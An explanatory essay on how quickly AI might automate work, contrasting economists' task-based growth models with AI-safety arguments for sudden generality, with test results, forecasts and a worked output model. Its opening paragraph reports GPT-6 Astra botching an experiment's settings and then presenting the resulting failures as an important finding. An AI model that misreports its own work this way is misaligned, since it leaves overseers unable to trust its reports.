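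Epoch sends back work that meets only 65% of the requirements, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the result of every task in the test if a person had submitted it. The models are also not necessarily two-thirds of the way to full automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A manager would have to throw out the conclusion of such a report, even though much of the rest could be sound.

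Partial success can be of little use when work has to meet every requirement. Suppose a task has ten requirements, the work is usable only if it meets all ten, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If the chance is 65% per requirement, the model produces usable work about 1% of the time. At 90% it does so 35% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, so the rise would be less steep, but the pattern would be similar. Quality can improve steadily for years with little effect on how much work a firm hands over to AI, and then a last small improvement can have a large effect, which may seem sudden to the person whose task it is.

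Fable 5.1 already produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing tasks as models master them makes the average score harder to interpret, because it can stay near 65% while the number of automated tasks grows.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two newer models and four others. None met the standard for employees, although the two newer models lead Epoch's general index of AI ability. All of this evidence comes from a single organisation that mostly does research. The models did better on its clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that call for judgment, so an office with more routine work might already be able to hand over more to AI.

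### From better models to wider use

Better performance does not automatically lead to more use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines how businesses that pay for ChatGPT use its most capable models. Between April and November 2026, weekly requests to those models per active user grew 3.5-fold, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Across 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales, use tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6, released in July, had improved more on GDPval, but the correlation was weak (0.34).

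A correlation of 0.34 means that gains on GDPval account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments (0.34² ≈ 0.12). With only 19 departments, the correlation could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval, about −0.14 to 0.69, includes zero. OpenAI's researchers conclude that such tests may help forecast use but don't capture everything that drives it.

The weak link is informative because these users' employers had already bought access, which removed one of the main obstacles. To try a better model, the users mostly just had to select it. The link may be weak partly because GDPval's tasks don't closely match a given department's work. The study also counts requests, and a person can send more of them without handing over any task. A firm that wants a model to do the work alone faces larger obstacles. Mertens and colleagues gave their models everything each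 task required, and they note that a firm may find this difficult or expensive, or that regulations may prevent it.

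## Sudden generality: where the two views part

Many writers on AI safety expect sudden generality, in which AI goes from doing some work to doing nearly all of it in a short time. This expectation combines two separate claims, that AI's ability is even across jobs and that it grows suddenly.

Automation can spread evenly or unevenly across tasks, and either pattern can be gradual or sudden. The rising tide that Mertens and colleagues measured in text tasks is fairly even and gradual. Factory automation was uneven and gradual, as robots took over welding and spray-painting in car plants over decades and left many other tasks to people. Progress was uneven and sudden in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods do, while biologists' other work hardly changed. Even and sudden progress has no clear precedent. An example would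 be a model that fails at most office jobs in January and can do nearly any job by December.

### The case for sudden generality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic argument in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which expresses the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort spent improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once AI does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to the optimization power available for the next. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom thought this process would probably be explosive once it began, but he did not predict when it would begin.

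*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives the argument a timeline. In early 2027, a fictional company builds an AI that codes better than the best human engineers. The company automates its own research over the following months, and by the end of the year it has an AI far better than people at every kind of mental work. Even in this scenario, AI ability is uneven for a while, because coding comes first and most physical work last.

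The argument has four premises, and economists dispute each of them.

**One general ability drives progress on most tasks.** The same language model can draft a contract and debug a program, and better reasoning helps with both. Economists can point to a long record of slower change. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used ChatGPT to estimate when American businesses automated each of many tasks. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year machines took over roughly 2% of the tasks that people still did, and neither the personal computer nor the internet changed that pace much. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, replies that AI can now carry over what it learns from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect.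 That is a good reason not to extrapolate the old trend. The broad gains that Mertens and colleagues found are direct evidence for the premise, but only for text tasks.

**AI automates AI research early, which speeds up everything else.** *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems. AI companies already report that their models speed up their research. But research is also a bundle of tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises an argument by the economist Benjamin Jones that the hardest steps to improve limit what AI can add. For example, however quickly AI researchers think of experiments, they need computing power to run them.

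*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the task model to this problem. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher, but they help only with tasks AI can already do. A model that ignores this limit implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Defenders of the premise can reply that AI also gains new abilities, so it keeps taking over steps that extra copies could not speed up. The strength of the loop remains an open question, and, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, positive feedback alone does not imply runaway growth.

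**An AI that can replace a whole worker needs no task-by-task redesign.** Factory owners had to rearrange their plants to benefit fully from electric motors, but a "drop-in remote worker", as the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner called it in 2024, would use the same email and video calls as a new employee. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, object that someone still has to check the work. Computing power makes the work cheaper, but checking it takes human time. Using AI to check it can create false confidence, because models share blind spots. Firms that hire fewer junior staff also train fewer future experts who could do the checking. One reply is that managers do not check everything a trusted employee does, and could come to trust a reliable AI similarly. Current models have not earned that trust, since none of those that Epoch AI tested in November met its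 standard for employees.

**The remaining bottlenecks fall quickly.** Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, because robots now mostly need ordinary hardware engineering and more training. Energy would then limit growth more than labour would. This premise has the least support, because Bayesian Investor cites two demonstrations of robot dexterity, while GDPval and the study by Mertens and colleagues leave out physical work.

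Some safety writers expect gradual change. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that developers will first build a slightly worse version of any powerful system, which will already be useful. Doubling in four years still means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

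### How output grows as machines take over

The task model can produce either a modest gain or an explosion in output, depending on the share of tasks that machines take over. Suppose that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. All tasks count equally, and L workers, who are equally good at every task, do all of them at first. Machines then take over a share s of the tasks and do them for free in unlimited amounts.

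1. With σ at 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ in the production function is −1. Output is therefore 1 divided by the average of 1/y across all tasks, where y is the amount of each task that gets done.
2. At first the workers spread out evenly. If the whole range of tasks has length 1, y equals L for every task, the average of 1/y is 1/L, and output is L.
3. For the free tasks, y becomes infinite and 1/y becomes zero.
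4. The workers all move to the remaining share of tasks, 1 − s. Each of these now gets L/(1−s), so its 1/y is (1−s)/L.
5. The average of 1/y across all tasks, free ones included, is (1−s) × (1−s)/L, or (1−s)²/L. Output is the inverse, L/(1−s)².

Output has therefore grown by a factor of 1/(1−s)². Half of the exponent comes from removing scarce tasks, and the other half from concentrating workers on the remaining tasks. If workers cannot move, output grows only by a factor of 1/(1−s). The table also shows the result for σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use.

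| Share of tasks made free | Output multiple, workers move (σ = 0.5) | Workers cannot move (σ = 0.5) | Workers move (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 27 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 720 |

In the first of these cases, going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by 100, as much as going from zero to 90%.

Forecasts can differ considerably depending on whether displaced workers are assumed to move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI made all cognitive work free, and this work accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. They hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so the displaced office workers add nothing elsewhere. In the simple model above, with σ at 0.3, letting these workers move would raise the gain to nearly 80%. But that assumes an accountant can immediately do a nurse's or an electrician's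 work as well as anyone.

Permanent bottlenecks would stop output from growing without limit, but output could still rise enormously. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes this point against economists who treat bottlenecks as a decisive objection. The dispute is therefore mainly about how fast s approaches 1, and whether people will always have to do some tasks.

### Economists who model full automation

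Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this limit in 2017, using a model that takes the pace of automation as given. They found that hard-to-improve tasks can restrain growth indefinitely, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what this would do to wages. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the difficulty of the hardest task machines can do grows exponentially. Wages can rise forever if human work has no maximum difficulty and enough of it is very hard. But if there is a maximum, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse. In their simulations of full automation within 20 years and within five, growth is about ten times as fast as under business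 as usual.

In their model, wages can also collapse earlier. Once the remaining human tasks no longer need the whole workforce, some workers must compete with machines on tasks that both can do, and this competition sets everyone's wage. In one scenario, AI rapidly takes over much cognitive work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages fall at first, then recover once the economy has built up enough capital to make labour scarce again.

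*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do all work and that computing power grows without limit. In its model, growth depends on bottleneck work, such as producing energy, but not on supplementary work, such as live performance. Machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. A worker can then earn no more than the cost of doing the same work by computer. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing and the workforce does not.

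Restrepo also shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AI, provided that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. The comparison is with an economy that has not yet used AI for any work, so wages can still peak partway through the transition and then fall. He finds that growth is faster but does not explode, even when AI does all the science. That result depends on computing power growing at a fixed rate, which rules out AI speeding up the production of its own chips.

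His model also gives two versions of the transition. If computing power is scarce, automation is gradual, because firms wait until automating a task is worth the computing power it uses. If computing power is plentiful but the methods are missing, firms automate each task as soon as someone finds out how, and the workers who did that task can suddenly lose income.

Jones and Tonetti use the historical record to predict how quickly automation will raise growth. If automation continues at its past pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Capital receives all income if machines take over every task, but labour's share eventually rises towards 100% if some tasks always need people.

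In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks permanently require humans. Growth statistics could therefore look normal for decades even if full automation were coming.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will not come until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. A post by Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), repeats his observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person still grows by about 2% a year.

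### Science and the Riemann hypothesis

Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% to productivity over ten years leaves out AI-driven science, because he thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely in that time. Critics object that AI-driven science could have the largest effect of all, since a discovery can make every later year's work more productive. Aghion and Simon Bunel calculated much larger gains than Acemoglu did, but according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), they too expected the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

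In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The conjecture is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving one of them, or substantially helping to, by 2040.

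The proof undercuts Acemoglu's reason for leaving out science, because AI has made a major advance well within the ten years. But how much to add to the 0.66% is much less clear. The proof has little direct effect on output, and mathematics is unusually easy to automate. A computer can easily check a proof without a laboratory experiment, whereas a promising drug has to go through clinical trials that take years. Mathematics may therefore be far ahead of the sciences that do most to raise productivity.

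### General and uneven at once

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, argues that a model can be both general and uneven. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

Mollick asked the model to turn a small keyboard into a game console. It worked out how to control the lights and wrote six playable games on the first try. He then asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

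In these trials, AI's performance is uneven within a task more than between occupations. The same model can do the research, design and coding for a website and still misjudge what readers will enjoy. A firm would still need someone with taste, even if that person did much less of the work. The trials are one enthusiast's experience, and Mollick's definition leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people.

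### Forecasts

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

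The word "every" makes these dates later, because one difficult occupation can delay the milestone. The panel may also be underestimating the pace. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came 14 years before the 2040 deadline in the panel's earlier question.

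Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026).

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, close to sudden generality, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in this scenario, the median economist expected annual GDP growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% in the overall forecast. Specialists at AI companies and policy institutes expected 5.3%. The experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI will improve.

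### Output and danger

The two groups also worry about different outcomes. Economists usually ask how AI will affect output and wages, which depend on the whole range of tasks. Safety writers mostly ask when AI could cause a catastrophe, which may require only one strong ability. An AI that cannot care for a patient or rewire a house may still be able to break into a bank's computers.

Jones, whose models predict slow growth, sees this danger too. Weak links delay the benefits of AI because production needs every link to work, but they may bring the risks forward because an attacker needs to break only one. He gives the example of a criminal who could use an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.
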